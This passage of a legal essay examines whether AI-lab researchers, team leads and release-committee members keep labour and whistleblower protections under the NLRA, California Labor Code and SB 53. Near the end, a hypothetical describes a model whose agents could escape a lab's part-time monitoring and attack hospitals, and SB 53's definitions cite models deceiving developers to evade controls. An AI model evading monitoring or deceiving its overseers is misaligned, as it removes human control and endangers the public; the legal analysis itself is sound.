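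In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet, Inc.* (1982), the NLRB held that a dealership had broken the law by firing six salesmen who had signed union cards, but not by firing Doss, a crew chief, whom everyone agreed was a supervisor. The Board overruled earlier cases in which it had protected supervisors whose dismissal formed part of a campaign against employees. It accepted that firing a supervisor for taking part in union activity almost always affects employees, but called that effect incidental. Under the ruling, such a dismissal is lawful even if the employer hopes it will frighten employees. Bethel (1982), in *The NLRB and the Discharge of Supervisors*, called the ruling a "questionable reform".

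The Board kept a few exceptions, which protect a supervisor only because punishing him would interfere with employees' rights. An employer may not fire a supervisor for:

- giving evidence against it at a Board hearing, or in a grievance procedure under a union contract;
- refusing to commit an unfair labour practice;
- failing to prevent employees from forming a union.

A lab could not fire a supervising lead for testifying to the Board that the lab had dismissed the researcher over a protected letter. But the exceptions would not protect him if he warned a regulator about a model. The exception for testimony covers Board hearings and contract grievances, so it would not cover evidence about AI safety given to a congressional committee.

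Doss had questioned dismissals that turned out to be illegal, but nobody argued that the dealership had fired him for protesting against an unfair labour practice. The Board therefore left open whether the Act protects a supervisor who is fired for such a protest. A lead who told his director that firing the researcher was unlawful could argue that he was resisting the violation, as a supervisor does when he refuses to take part in one. The lab would answer that the Act protects a supervisor for refusing to break the law himself, but not for objecting when others do.

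The researcher is not a supervisor, however much expert judgment her work takes, because nobody reports to her. The self-employed contractor is outside the NLRA whatever work he does. The team lead is probably an employee if he only reviews code and suggests tasks that colleagues can decline. He is probably a supervisor if he decides who works on what for months at a time, or if the lab normally follows his advice on hiring or pay. Even if he is not a supervisor, the lab could argue that he is a managerial employee.

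## Managers: Yeshiva University and the engineers of General Dynamics

A managerial employee is someone who makes or carries out company policy with real discretion. This exclusion doesn't require authority over colleagues, so it could apply to the team lead and also to a researcher with no direct reports who helps decide whether a model is ready for release.

### An exclusion that is not in the Act

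The Board, not Congress, developed the managerial category in the 1940s, when it was deciding which workers a single union could represent together. Because buyers and expediters could make commitments on the company's behalf, the Board separated them from production workers.

After 1947 the Board treated managers as outside the Act, but in 1970 it decided to protect most of them. Lenox, a manager at an Arkansas electricity cooperative, was one of the first to benefit when the Board ordered the cooperative to reinstate him. In 1971 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the order because it read the Act as excluding all managers. The exclusion can therefore prevent managers from getting their jobs back, as well as from unionizing.

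The Supreme Court took up the question in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974). A union wanted to represent 25 buyers at an aerospace plant in Wheatfield, New York. The Board's lawyer told the Court that the buyers bought everything from light bulbs to sophisticated components. According to the opinion, they could usually choose suppliers and negotiate prices, and could place orders of less than $5,000 on their own signature. The buyers voted 15–9 for the union, and the company refused to bargain.

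The Court held in *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co*, by five votes to four, that the Act excludes all managers. It relied mainly on the history of the 1947 amendments. Congress had named supervisors in response to the ruling on foremen, and the majority inferred that it considered people higher up so plainly outside the Act that it saw no need to name them. Justice White wrote for the four justices who would not have excluded managers as a class. His conclusion fits the text better, because the Act's list of exclusions names supervisors but not managers, which suggests that Congress left managers covered.

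The Court sent the question of whether the buyers were managers back to the Board, which found in 1975 that they were not.

### What the professors decided together

Six years after *Bell Aerospace*, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to a large group of professionals, the full-time faculty at ten schools of a private university in New York. They too had voted for a union, and the university had refused to bargain with it.

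The faculty at each of Yeshiva's schools decided the curriculum, the grading system, the admission standards and the timetable. They also made recommendations about hiring, promotion and tenure, which the administration nearly always followed. One dean estimated that 98% of the faculty's hiring recommendations took effect. When the director of one school proposed moving it to Brooklyn to attract students, the faculty said no and the school stayed in Manhattan.

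The Board argued that the professors were not aligned with management, because the university expected them to use independent professional judgment and did not assess them on how well they carried out its policies. A union, in the Board's view, therefore could not divide their loyalty. Five justices disagreed, reasoning that a university's business is education and that professors who pursue academic excellence are pursuing the university's own policy. The faculty's professional interests, they wrote, "cannot be separated from those of the institution". They added that, in industrial terms, the faculty chose the product, the terms of sale and the customers.

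It made no difference that the administration could veto the faculty's decisions, because it rarely did. As with supervisors, an effective recommendation was enough.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, thought the professors had influence because they were experts, not because the university had made them its representatives. The administration did not penalise them for giving bad advice, and it treated their criticism as academic freedom, not disloyalty. He also warned that an employer could avoid bargaining over pay by consulting its staff on many smaller matters and accepting their advice when it suited. A lab that lets researchers vote on safety questions could gain the same advantage, even unintentionally.

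The majority said it did not mean to exclude all professionals. A professor does not become a manager by deciding the content of her own courses, evaluating her own students or supervising her own research. The Supreme Court said professionals are aligned with management only if their activities go beyond what similar professionals routinely do. Those who make routine decisions on projects assigned to them remain employees.

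### Later tests for universities

*Yeshiva* left the Board to work out how much influence makes a faculty managerial. *How Managerial are Faculty?*, by the American Association of University Professors, reports that the association told the Board that university administrators had become more top-down since 1980. If so, a faculty might still have the committees that Yeshiva's faculty had but much less power.

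The Board set out a test in *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014). It examines who controls five areas of decision-making and gives the most weight to the first three:

- academic programmes;
- enrolment;
- finances;
- academic policies, such as grading;
- personnel policies and decisions.

The university must prove that the faculty actually control these decisions or that the administration almost always follows their recommendations. A handbook that describes a powerful committee does not prove this by itself.

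In a 2019 case about the University of Southern California, the D.C. Circuit accepted most of this test but rejected the Board's rule that teachers without a path to tenure could be managers through a committee only if they made up a majority of its members. The court objected that *Yeshiva* treated a faculty as a body whose members share its authority even when they disagree. It told the Board to ask instead whether the university had included these teachers in a body with managerial power. The Board adopted that approach in *Elon University* (2021).

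### The engineers who led projects

Lab researchers are more like aerospace engineers than professors. The NLRB's *General Dynamics Corp* (1974) concerned the company's Convair division in San Diego, where a union wanted to represent professional and administrative staff. The company objected to including about 1,064 senior engineers and scientists, partly because many of them led projects.

Convair ran hundreds of projects at once. Each engineer worked on projects under various leaders but had one departmental supervisor for personnel matters. An engineer could lead one project while working as an ordinary member of another. When a project ended, its leader no longer had that role until management assigned them another project to lead.

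A project leader planned the work, set the schedule and proposed a budget, which management reviewed and set. The leader also decided how many people the project needed, usually asked for them by name, assigned their tasks and could have someone removed from the team. But project leaders generally could not hire, promote, reward or discipline anyone.

The company argued that these engineers made policy because their technical judgments could change the direction of the business. The Board accepted that the judgments had this effect but held that most of the engineers were not managers, because they made technical recommendations and people above them decided whether to follow them. The Board compared them to a lawyer or accountant, who does not become a manager when a company changes its policy on their advice. It also noted that the company's argument would give Convair about two supervisors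 for every worker.

*General Dynamics* is an old decision, but the Supreme Court cited it with approval in *Yeshiva*, giving engineers who act as "project captains" as an example of professionals who remain employees despite substantial responsibility for planning. A team lead can therefore rely on it to show that he is not a manager. It is less useful for showing that he is not a supervisor, because the Board relied partly on the engineers' use of professional judgment when they assigned work, and the Supreme Court rejected that kind of reasoning in *Kentucky River*.

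### Experiments and safety evaluations

A researcher who designs an experiment does the same kind of work as Convair's project leaders. She chooses the methods, plans the schedule and asks for computing time. She remains an employee even if the experiment is expensive, as long as someone else sets the budget.

Writing a model's safety evaluation is also professional work, even when it changes what the company does. If an evaluator reports that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the chief executive cancels the launch because of her finding, the chief executive has made the policy decision. At Convair, management was almost certain to agree when a team recommended against pursuing a programme, but the NLRB still regarded the team's members as employees.

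The lab could answer that, in the same decision, the Board excluded Convair's price estimators, who worked out what a project would cost and took part in negotiations with customers. The contracts staff had formal authority over the deal but lacked the technical knowledge to overrule the estimators. If nobody above the researcher can assess her evaluation, and her verdict in practice decides whether the model is released, she looks more like an estimator. The comparison is not strong, because the majority barely explained how the estimators differed from the engineers, and one of the three Board members would have protected the estimators.

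### The committee that can block a release

The risk is greater for a researcher who votes on releases, such as one with a permanent seat on a nine-member committee that must approve each new model. The closest precedent is Convair's change analysis board, which decided how to make the modifications that customers requested. Each department had a permanent representative who could commit the department to the board's decisions, and those decisions appeared to be final. The NLRB excluded the board's members as managers, although some came from the same job categories as the project leaders. It gave its reasons in a one-sentence footnote, so the precedent offers little reasoning to apply to the researcher, even though the facts are similar.

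*Yeshiva* strengthens the lab's case. Deciding whether to sell a model, with what safeguards and to which customers closely resembles the decisions that made the professors managers. If the chief executive can overrule the committee but rarely does, his veto will not help the employee. Having only one vote in nine will not help her either if a court applies the reasoning of the University of Southern California case to a company.

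She might argue that she is on the committee to protect the public, not to represent the company. The Board made a similar argument for the professors and lost. A lab that describes safety as its mission could reply that she and the company want the same thing, so her argument would be weakest at labs with the strongest public commitments to safety.

She would do better to argue that she has little power. If the chief executive regularly makes his own inquiries and reaches a different decision, the committee only advises him. If she attends to present test results and has no vote, she is doing her ordinary job. A temporary seat for a single launch might also help her, because the Board relied partly on the Convair members' role being permanent, but this argument is untested.

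Written rules can also reduce a committee's discretion. Convair's budget analysts could refuse a proposed budget that didn't comply with company policy, and the Board held that they were not managers. The Tenth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation* (2019), which is not binding precedent, concerned buyers at a nuclear plant. In 2000 a regional director of the Board had found that they were managers. When the union tried again in 2016, the regional director found that they were not. He later explained that, among other changes, the plant was putting fewer purchases out to competitive bidding and the buyers had a smaller role in evaluating suppliers' responses. The court upheld his decision.

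The buyers chose suppliers, but only for purchases that others had authorised, and they had to use a pre-approved list for items that affected safety. By the same reasoning, a committee member who checks a model's test scores against a limit set by the lab's directors is less likely to count as a manager than one who decides whether the model's safeguards are adequate. Precise safety rules could therefore preserve the labour rights of the people who apply them.

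If the researcher is a manager, the lab can generally fire her for signing a letter about understaffing, while a colleague without a committee seat could sign the same letter and be protected. This gives a lab some reason to offer seats to likely critics, as Brennan feared, although members of a powerless committee would keep their protection. A researcher might still reasonably accept a seat, because a vote that can stop a dangerous release may matter more to her than the right to join colleagues in protesting one.

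### Drafting the safety framework

Many labs publish a safety framework, which explains which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Whether a researcher who drafts one is a manager depends on who decides what it contains. If executives take other advice and rewrite her draft, she is in the same position as the company lawyer. She is probably a manager if they routinely adopt what she writes, because she is then effectively recommending policy.

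The content of the policies matters too. The NLRB could not decide whether two manufacturing engineers at Convair were managers. One directed the establishment of "weld manufacturing policies and procedures", and the other established procedures for fusion welding. The NLRB let both vote in the union election but left their votes open to challenge.

A researcher who writes the procedure for testing a model's knowledge of virology resembles these engineers, because she sets a technical method that her colleagues must follow. She has a good argument that this is professional work. That argument would be weaker if she also decided which test result would stop a release, because she would then be choosing how much risk the company should accept.

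### Professionals and people who hold secrets

Section 2(12) of the NLRA defines professional employees, whom the Act protects. Their work is mainly intellectual and varied, and produces results that an employer cannot standardise by the hour. It requires advanced knowledge, usually gained through long specialised study, and the consistent use of judgment. Most research jobs at an AI lab probably fit this definition.

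An engineer whose job falls outside the definition of a professional is still an employee. The distinction mainly affects bargaining units, because the Board may not put professionals and other staff in the same unit unless most of the professionals vote for it. Convair's budget analysts did not qualify as professionals, so the Board put them in the unit for other staff.

Knowing valuable secrets almost never makes lab staff "confidential employees", whom the Board keeps out of bargaining units. In *NLRB v. Hendricks County Rural Electric Membership Corp.* (1981), the Supreme Court approved the Board's narrow definition, which covers people who assist, in a confidential capacity, the managers responsible for the employer's labour-relations policy. An electricity cooperative in Indiana had fired Mary Weatherman, the chief executive's secretary, after she signed a petition to reinstate a colleague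 who had lost an arm at work. She did no confidential work on labour relations, so the NLRA protected her.

At a lab, the definition might fit an assistant who helps the head of personnel plan the company's response to a union, but it would not fit a researcher who knows how the lab trained an unreleased model. The researcher must still keep that information secret under her confidentiality agreement and trade secret law, but knowing it does not take away her right to join colleagues in a complaint about their work.

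The researcher keeps her Section 7 rights while she designs experiments and reports results, but would probably lose them if she took a permanent seat on a committee whose votes decide releases. The team lead is not a manager just because he makes technical decisions about his project, but he may still be a supervisor because of how he assigns colleagues to it. The self-employed contractor is not covered by the NLRA, whether or not he sits on the committee.

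## How the tests sort staff in a lab with little hierarchy

The rules on supervisors and managers grew out of disputes at factories, hospitals and universities, where people usually knew who was in charge of whom. That is often less clear at an AI lab. Some labs have few formal ranks, and people lead projects without fixed authority over their colleagues. Whether the NLRA protects someone there depends on how the lab actually makes decisions, which may differ from how it describes itself.

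### How labs are organised

For years OpenAI gave its engineers and researchers the same title, "member of the technical staff". Bob McGrew, its former head of research, explains why in a Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. At older labs such as Google Brain, people with doctorates did the research and software engineers wrote the code, but OpenAI wanted its researchers to do both. Anthropic also used a single title for everyone it hired in research or engineering, according to its July 2025 recruiting page, *Join the team making AI safe*.

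A former employee writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that a few people at the company would build a prototype without asking permission, and a team would form around it if it looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, existed before the company pushed for a launch. The head of that project called each researcher a "mini-executive". About seventeen people built Codex, and the former employee recalls that they needed coordination but not much direction.

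xAI goes further and calls itself flat. In xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, a job advertisement that was online in May 2026, the company says everyone does hands-on work and leadership goes to those who show initiative. It uses the same description in xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, so a lab that calls itself flat may still have managers.

The largest labs have also outgrown their early structure. OpenAI went from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year before the former employee left, which strained its reporting lines. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). By October 2025 Anthropic was looking for a manager to run several engineering teams and set their direction with technical leads. As of April 2026, Anthropic's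 *Join our team* listed vacancies for a "Senior+ Software Engineer" and a "Staff Research Engineer". Older technology companies also use these grades, though an employee's internal title may differ from the advertised grade.

Anthropic often splits the leadership of a team between two people. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, a 2024 job advertisement, it explains that leading research, engineering, project management and people management on a larger team is too much for one person. It therefore paired a technical lead with a manager who handled careers, performance and hiring. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, online in January 2026, describes a similar pairing between a manager and an "individual contributor research lead", the industry's term for a lead with no direct reports. But the two also work together on hiring and "people development",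 so the lead may have some influence over colleagues' careers.

Other jobs combine both kinds of leadership. In October 2025 Anthropic advertised for an engineering manager who would spend most of the time writing and reviewing code but also hire people and manage their performance.

### Six roles in a lab of sixty

Suppose a lab has sixty people. A chief executive and a research director run it, and four managers have direct reports. Ten people work in finance, law, recruiting and operations. The other forty-four are researchers and engineers who all have the same title. Four of them take turns leading projects, three are permanent leads, and four have permanent seats on a committee that approves new models. The remaining thirty-three have none of these roles, though many of them direct AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

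The table shows how the NLRA would probably treat each role.

| Role | Likely result | Deciding fact | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher without reports | Protected | She has no authority over colleagues and does not decide policy | Little |
| Rotating project lead | Probably protected | Whether her turns follow a pattern, and whether she chooses who does what | Some |
| Permanent lead without power over pay | Could go either way | Whether he decides what colleagues work on for months at a time | A great deal |
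| Manager with reports | Not protected | She hires people or rewards them, or the lab normally follows her advice on it | Little |
| Member of the release committee | Probably not protected | Whether the committee's votes normally decide what the lab releases | Some |
| Researcher who directs many AI agents | Protected | The agents are not "other employees" | Little on the wording, but the point may be untested |

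It is unclear whether a rotating lead, who may run a project for six months before returning to ordinary work, is a supervisor while she is in charge. The lab could argue that she is one on every working day of those six months. She could answer that the Board should look at a longer period, over which her turns as lead are as irregular as those of the rotating nurses in *Oakwood*, who kept their rights. If the lab is right, she might be protected when she signs a letter in March but lose that protection when she takes over a project in April.

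A uniform job title may make the permanent lead more likely to count as a supervisor. Mondaq's *Union Election Petition At Shipping Company Dismissed After NLRB Region Finds Supervisory Status* (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling by a regional director of the Board on eight people who oversaw clerks at a shipping company in Long Beach, California. The company failed to prove that the eight assigned work, because job descriptions in the clerks' union contract already fixed the clerks' overall duties and the eight only handed out single tasks, such as following up on an overdue account. The title "member of technical staff" says very little about a person's duties, so a lead who chooses a colleague's project may be deciding her overall duties. If colleagues choose their own projects, as the former employee says researchers at OpenAI tended to do, nobody has assigned the work.

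The eight were still supervisors because they responsibly directed the clerks: each oversaw a team of four to eleven people every day and was accountable for their work. A lab would need similar evidence about its permanent lead, and a general statement that he is accountable for a project may not be enough. For example, in a March 2026 advertisement for a "Technical Lead Manager", Anthropic makes the person accountable for the reliability of certain systems, which is different from being accountable for colleagues' work.

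Splitting leadership between a technical lead and an engineering manager, as Anthropic does, helps the lead only if the split holds in practice. In another advertisement, from June 2026, Anthropic gives the technical plan to the lead and says the engineering manager "owns hiring and people development". That lead has a good argument that he can't hire or reward anyone, unless his recommendations are effective in practice, but who assigns the work is a separate question.

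Part-time supervision can be enough to make someone a supervisor, so the Anthropic manager who has reports but mostly writes and reviews code would very likely fall under the exclusion.

An employee with "manager" in their title is not necessarily a managerial employee. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes people who work with research teams to turn priorities into plans and handle trade-offs, on subjects that can include governance and whether a model is ready to launch. If they prepared the papers for a release committee but had no vote on it, that work would not ordinarily make them managerial employees.

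### People who direct AI agents

Section 2(11) defines a supervisor by authority over "other employees". An AI agent is not an employee in any ordinary sense, because the lab doesn't hire or pay it. A researcher who gives tasks to forty agents, corrects their work and shuts down the ones that fail therefore has no authority over an employee, however much judgment the work requires. This is one reading of the statute, and the Board or a court could read it differently.

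The question affects a growing share of lab staff. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to its prospectus, as summarised in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). In the third quarter its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. OpenAI's August 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes a team that builds systems to "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research. A lead who used to divide a project among four colleagues and now divides it among AI agents has lost the power that was most likely to make him a supervisor. Automation could therefore restore his labour rights, though it could also threaten his job.

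The argument is weaker if the agents pass work on to people. Suppose a researcher sets up an agent that hands out tasks to four junior colleagues. The lab could say that she is assigning their work through software. She could reply that the agent chose who did what, so she used no independent judgment. Her reply would be less convincing if she had written the agent's rules or regularly changed its choices.

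The lab could also argue that she is a managerial employee because her agents use a large computing budget. But the buyers at Bell Aerospace also spent their company's money, and the Board did not count them as managers. A researcher who spends a budget set by someone else should be at least as safe from that classification.

### Few supervisors, or a lab full of managers?

A flat structure can protect staff because few of them have enough authority to be supervisors. But if staff share in policy decisions, their employer can argue that they are all managers, as Yeshiva University did about its professors.

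The tests strongly protect people without reports, because the lab would have to prove that they had real authority. Many people in a flat lab lead by persuading colleagues and cannot make them follow. When the Codex team needed more engineers, for instance, it could only ask the managers of ChatGPT's engineers, who had the power to move them and lent the team two the next day. A lab might call such requests effective recommendations if its managers always granted them without looking into them, but it would need more evidence than one granted request.

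The lab's best reply is that somebody has to make decisions about people, and four managers cannot closely follow the work of forty-four researchers and engineers. The managers may therefore depend on the leads for advice about hiring and pay. If they normally follow that advice without checking it, the leads are supervisors. A lab with fewer managers probably depends on such advice more. But the imagined lab doesn't need extra supervisors to function, because each manager would have eleven people, as many as the largest team at the shipping company. The reply also applies only to the leads, since nobody relies solely on the other researchers' opinions of what their colleagues should earn.

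A lab could quote its own recruiting material to argue that everyone there is a manager. Anthropic told engineers in 2025 that they would have "as much input to Anthropic's direction and interests as anyone else", and it repeated most of that wording in *Shape how AI meets the world*, which was online in January 2026. A lawyer for the company could compare that input with the professors' influence at Yeshiva.

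The comparison with Yeshiva's professors fails without proof that the engineers' input determines the outcome. Yeshiva's administration nearly always followed its professors' recommendations, whereas people can have equal input into a decision that someone else makes. Anthropic's ownership suggests that control is concentrated at the top, since its seven founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Mint. Shareholders don't run a company from day to day, but this arrangement is hard to reconcile with the idea that its engineers govern it together.

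The account of OpenAI also supports the argument less than it first seems to. The former employee writes that the team doing the work usually makes the decision, without a central planning committee, but he is describing how teams design software, which is ordinary professional work. Months before the Codex team formed, OpenAI had set a goal of launching a coding agent, and he found its executives closely involved in the company's work. His "mini-executives" chose which ideas to try, much as professors direct their own research, and under *Yeshiva* that alone does not make anyone a manager.

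The argument is more dangerous for staff in a small lab that actually governs itself. The lab of sixty could hold a weekly meeting where all forty-four technical staff vote on which models to train and release. If the chief executive accepted almost every vote, the staff would closely resemble Yeshiva's faculty, and all forty-four could lose their rights at once. A company of 5,300 people would find it much harder to work that way.

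A lab would also struggle to argue both that a team's lead is a supervisor and that the other members are managers. It would support the first claim with evidence that the lead tells the others what to work on, and the second with evidence that they decide the lab's direction themselves. Both claims can be true if the staff vote on broad policy and the lead then hands out the work, but much of the evidence for one would weaken the other.

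An ordinary researcher's protection therefore depends more on her lack of authority over colleagues than on her part in discussions about the lab's plans. Even if the imagined lab won every dispute about its leads and committee members, thirty-three of its forty-four researchers and engineers would still be protected. To exclude them, the lab would have to prove that the technical staff as a whole control its policy.

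### Choosing whether to speak

Lab staff can't look up whether they count as supervisors or managers before they sign a letter, because the Board decides this from the facts of each case. In a dismissal case, it decides after the person has lost the job. The shipping dispute concerned only eight people in a conventional office, but the hearing lasted thirteen days and the case was pending for almost two years. Lawyers would probably have more to dispute at a lab with informal leadership.

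Staff can get a ruling without waiting for a dismissal by petitioning for a union election, as the shipping workers did. A petition needs more support than a letter from two colleagues, and the lab can reorganise its teams after the ruling. Recognising a union doesn't always settle employees' status. A Texas immigration organisation had voluntarily recognised a union that included some of its lawyers and legal assistants, but in May 2026 the Board agreed to reconsider whether those staff were supervisors, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *NLRB Will Rethink Immigration Atty Bargaining Unit*.

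Staff who guess wrong about whether they are supervisors can be harmed either way. A researcher who thinks her turn as project lead has made her a supervisor may keep quiet when the law would have protected her. A permanent lead who thinks he is an employee may sign the letter, lose his job and learn two years later that the NLRA gives him no remedy. Foreign staff have even more at stake. As Sum and colleagues point out, many technology workers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie their immigration status to their employer.

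Colleagues can reduce the risk by having only people with no direct reports and no committee seat sign a letter about staffing. The lab will then find it hard to challenge the signers' status, but the letter would carry less weight without senior names. A lead can also look for a law that doesn't depend on rank, such as the securities statutes. California's SB 53 covers staff according to their safety duties, although deciding who has those duties is also difficult.

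### Records that would help

Evidence about real decisions is the most useful, and it may be hard for a dismissed employee to reach. The former OpenAI employee recalls that the company ran on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that he received about ten emails in his whole time there. An employee who loses her job also loses access to those messages. The Board can subpoena them if the General Counsel takes up her case, but she will help its lawyers more if she can tell them what to look for:

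- messages that show who chose each person's project, and whether anyone turned one down;
- cases in which a manager rejected a lead's advice on hiring or pay, or checked it independently;
- reviews in which a lead's own rating or bonus fell because of a colleague's poor work;
- minutes that show how often the chief executive overruled the release committee.

A lead could keep dated notes of such events without writing down anything about how a model works. Copying the messages themselves is riskier because it may breach his confidentiality agreement, so he should ask a lawyer first. He should also record examples that hurt his case, since the lab is likely to find them.

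The lab could remove some of the doubt by telling each lead in writing whether he may assign colleagues to projects or recommend their pay. The Board would still look at what happened in practice, but a lab that had told a lead he had no such authority would find it harder to call him a supervisor after dismissing him. A lab that wants its senior staff to stay cautious has little reason to do this.

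Under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), a researcher keeps her protection even if she directs AI agents and joins in ordinary discussions about the lab's plans. A team lead who has lasting influence over who works on what cannot be sure he is protected. A self-employed contractor has no protection under the Act, even in a lab with little hierarchy.

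## California's SB 53 and the state laws around it

A team lead in California who can't tell whether the NLRA covers him may not need it. The state's whistleblower laws do not exclude supervisors or managers, and they protect people who act alone. Protection depends on what a report is about, who receives it and, under a 2025 law called SB 53, the employee's job.

### Reporting a suspected breach of law

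LawAI regards *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It allows an employee to report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but she remains protected if she turns out to be wrong. The employer may not retaliate or adopt a rule or policy that prevents such reports.

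The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a safety tester who tells her manager about a violation is protected even if doing so is part of her job. An employer also may not punish someone because it thinks she might make a report, because she refused to take part in illegal activity, or because a family member made a report. Some workers supplied to a lab by staffing agencies also have rights against the lab, because the definition of "employer" includes certain clients of those agencies.

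The section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secret information. A researcher who attaches unreleased training code to a report of illegal conduct may therefore lose her state protection from dismissal, even if the federal immunity stops the lab from suing her over the secret.

Section 1102.5 covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it does not protect a tester who tells the state about a dangerous but lawful release.

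### Talking about working conditions

Section 232.5 of the Labor Code bars California employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about the employer's working conditions, making them sign away the right to discuss those conditions, or punishing them for discussing them. The section doesn't limit whom employees may tell, so it can cover a conversation with a reporter, and it protects employees who act alone. The team lead could tell a newspaper that his group works eighty hours a week, even if he is a statutory supervisor with no rights under the NLRA.

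The section excludes proprietary information and trade secrets, so he could not reveal them. A lab might claim that even a team's testing schedule is proprietary. A warning about what a model could do to the public probably isn't about working conditions, for much the same reasons the nursing assistant lost in *Orchard Park*.

### What SB 53 adds for every employee

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

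California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives these companies new legal duties:

- A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and must comply with it.
- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
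- A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

Breaking one of these duties breaks state law, so any employee with reasonable cause to suspect a violation can use section 1102.5. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success. Before 2026, an employee who saw her lab skip a test it had publicly promised to run was protected for reporting it only if an older statute covered the facts. If the promise is in a large developer's framework, skipping the test is now a violation in itself.

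This protection depends on how much the lab has promised, because SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain topics but sets no standards for testing or safeguards. If a lab promises to test every model for virology skills before release, releasing an untested model clearly breaks that promise. Violations are much harder to identify when a lab promises only to "consider biological risks as appropriate," so its staff have less they can safely report.

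### What covered employees can report

SB 53 goes further by protecting covered employees who report a danger even if they have no reason to think that anyone has broken the law. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger to public health or safety must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk.

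A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
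- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents at different times. In its earlier article on whistleblower legislation, LawAI imagined tests showing that a model could guide terrorists in building conventional explosives. An employee could not report that as a catastrophic risk, however many people might die, because conventional explosives are not on the list. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could matter to staff who work on military contracts.

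LawAI also reads the law as excluding cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, but that reading may be too narrow. If a user ordered an attack and left an AI agent to plan and execute it, the attack would seem to fit the definition, because nobody oversaw or supervised it. An attack in which a person chose each target and approved each step would fall outside the definition.

Critics disagree about how much a whistleblower must prove, but SB 53 requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. She doesn't have to prove that more than 50 people would have died. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that a whistleblower would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, which takes more than a good-faith concern. Luskin's prediction that companies will litigate over the definitions is more convincing.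 An employee deciding whether to speak has no reliable way to estimate the damage from something that has never happened, and she may keep quiet because a court could later find her estimate unreasonable.

### One practice, two reports

Suppose a lab runs a new model as hundreds of agents on its own computers. A monitoring system alerts staff when an agent tries to access something off limits, but the lab switches it off at night to save money. The lab's framework describes monitoring only in general terms, and the lab has never publicly claimed to monitor the agents around the clock, so the practice breaks no law.

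The researcher's tests have shown that the model can break into outside networks. The researcher believes that an agent could escape the lab's control and shut down a group of hospitals, and that dozens of patients could die. A training engineer, whose job is to keep training runs on schedule, noticed the gap in the monitoring logs and reached the same conclusion. Each writes to the California Attorney General, and the lab fires both.

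The researcher is a covered employee on any plausible reading, because the lab employs her to assess whether its models are dangerous. If a court finds that she had reasonable cause for her belief, her dismissal was illegal. The engineer sent the same facts to the same office, but he has no claim under SB 53 unless he too was responsible for handling the risk. Section 1102.5 does not protect him because he had no violation to report.

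He would be much better protected if the lab had promised continuous monitoring in its framework, or had told customers on its website that it watched its agents at all times. He could then report a suspected violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect him whatever his job. Before deciding how to describe the danger, an employee in his position should therefore compare it with what the company has published.

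### Who is "responsible for" the risk

Whether the engineer is a covered employee depends partly on the definition of a critical safety incident. For SB 53's whistleblower rules, it means one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
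- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI describes a broad reading under which a substantial share of a lab's staff could qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Anyone who works on information security would qualify, because they help prevent theft of the model weights, which is one of the risks the definition covers. A training engineer would also qualify if he decides who can open the weight files. A narrow reading covers only the lab's safety team, or only those team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

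The text gives some support to the broad reading, because "addressing" covers more than testing and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. The lab could respond that the July 2025 draft protected every "employee" and the legislature later changed this to "covered employee". A reading that included almost everyone would undo that change. A court might well limit protection to people with some task connected to these incidents, which would include the engineer who controls access to the weights but not a colleague who only worries about theft.

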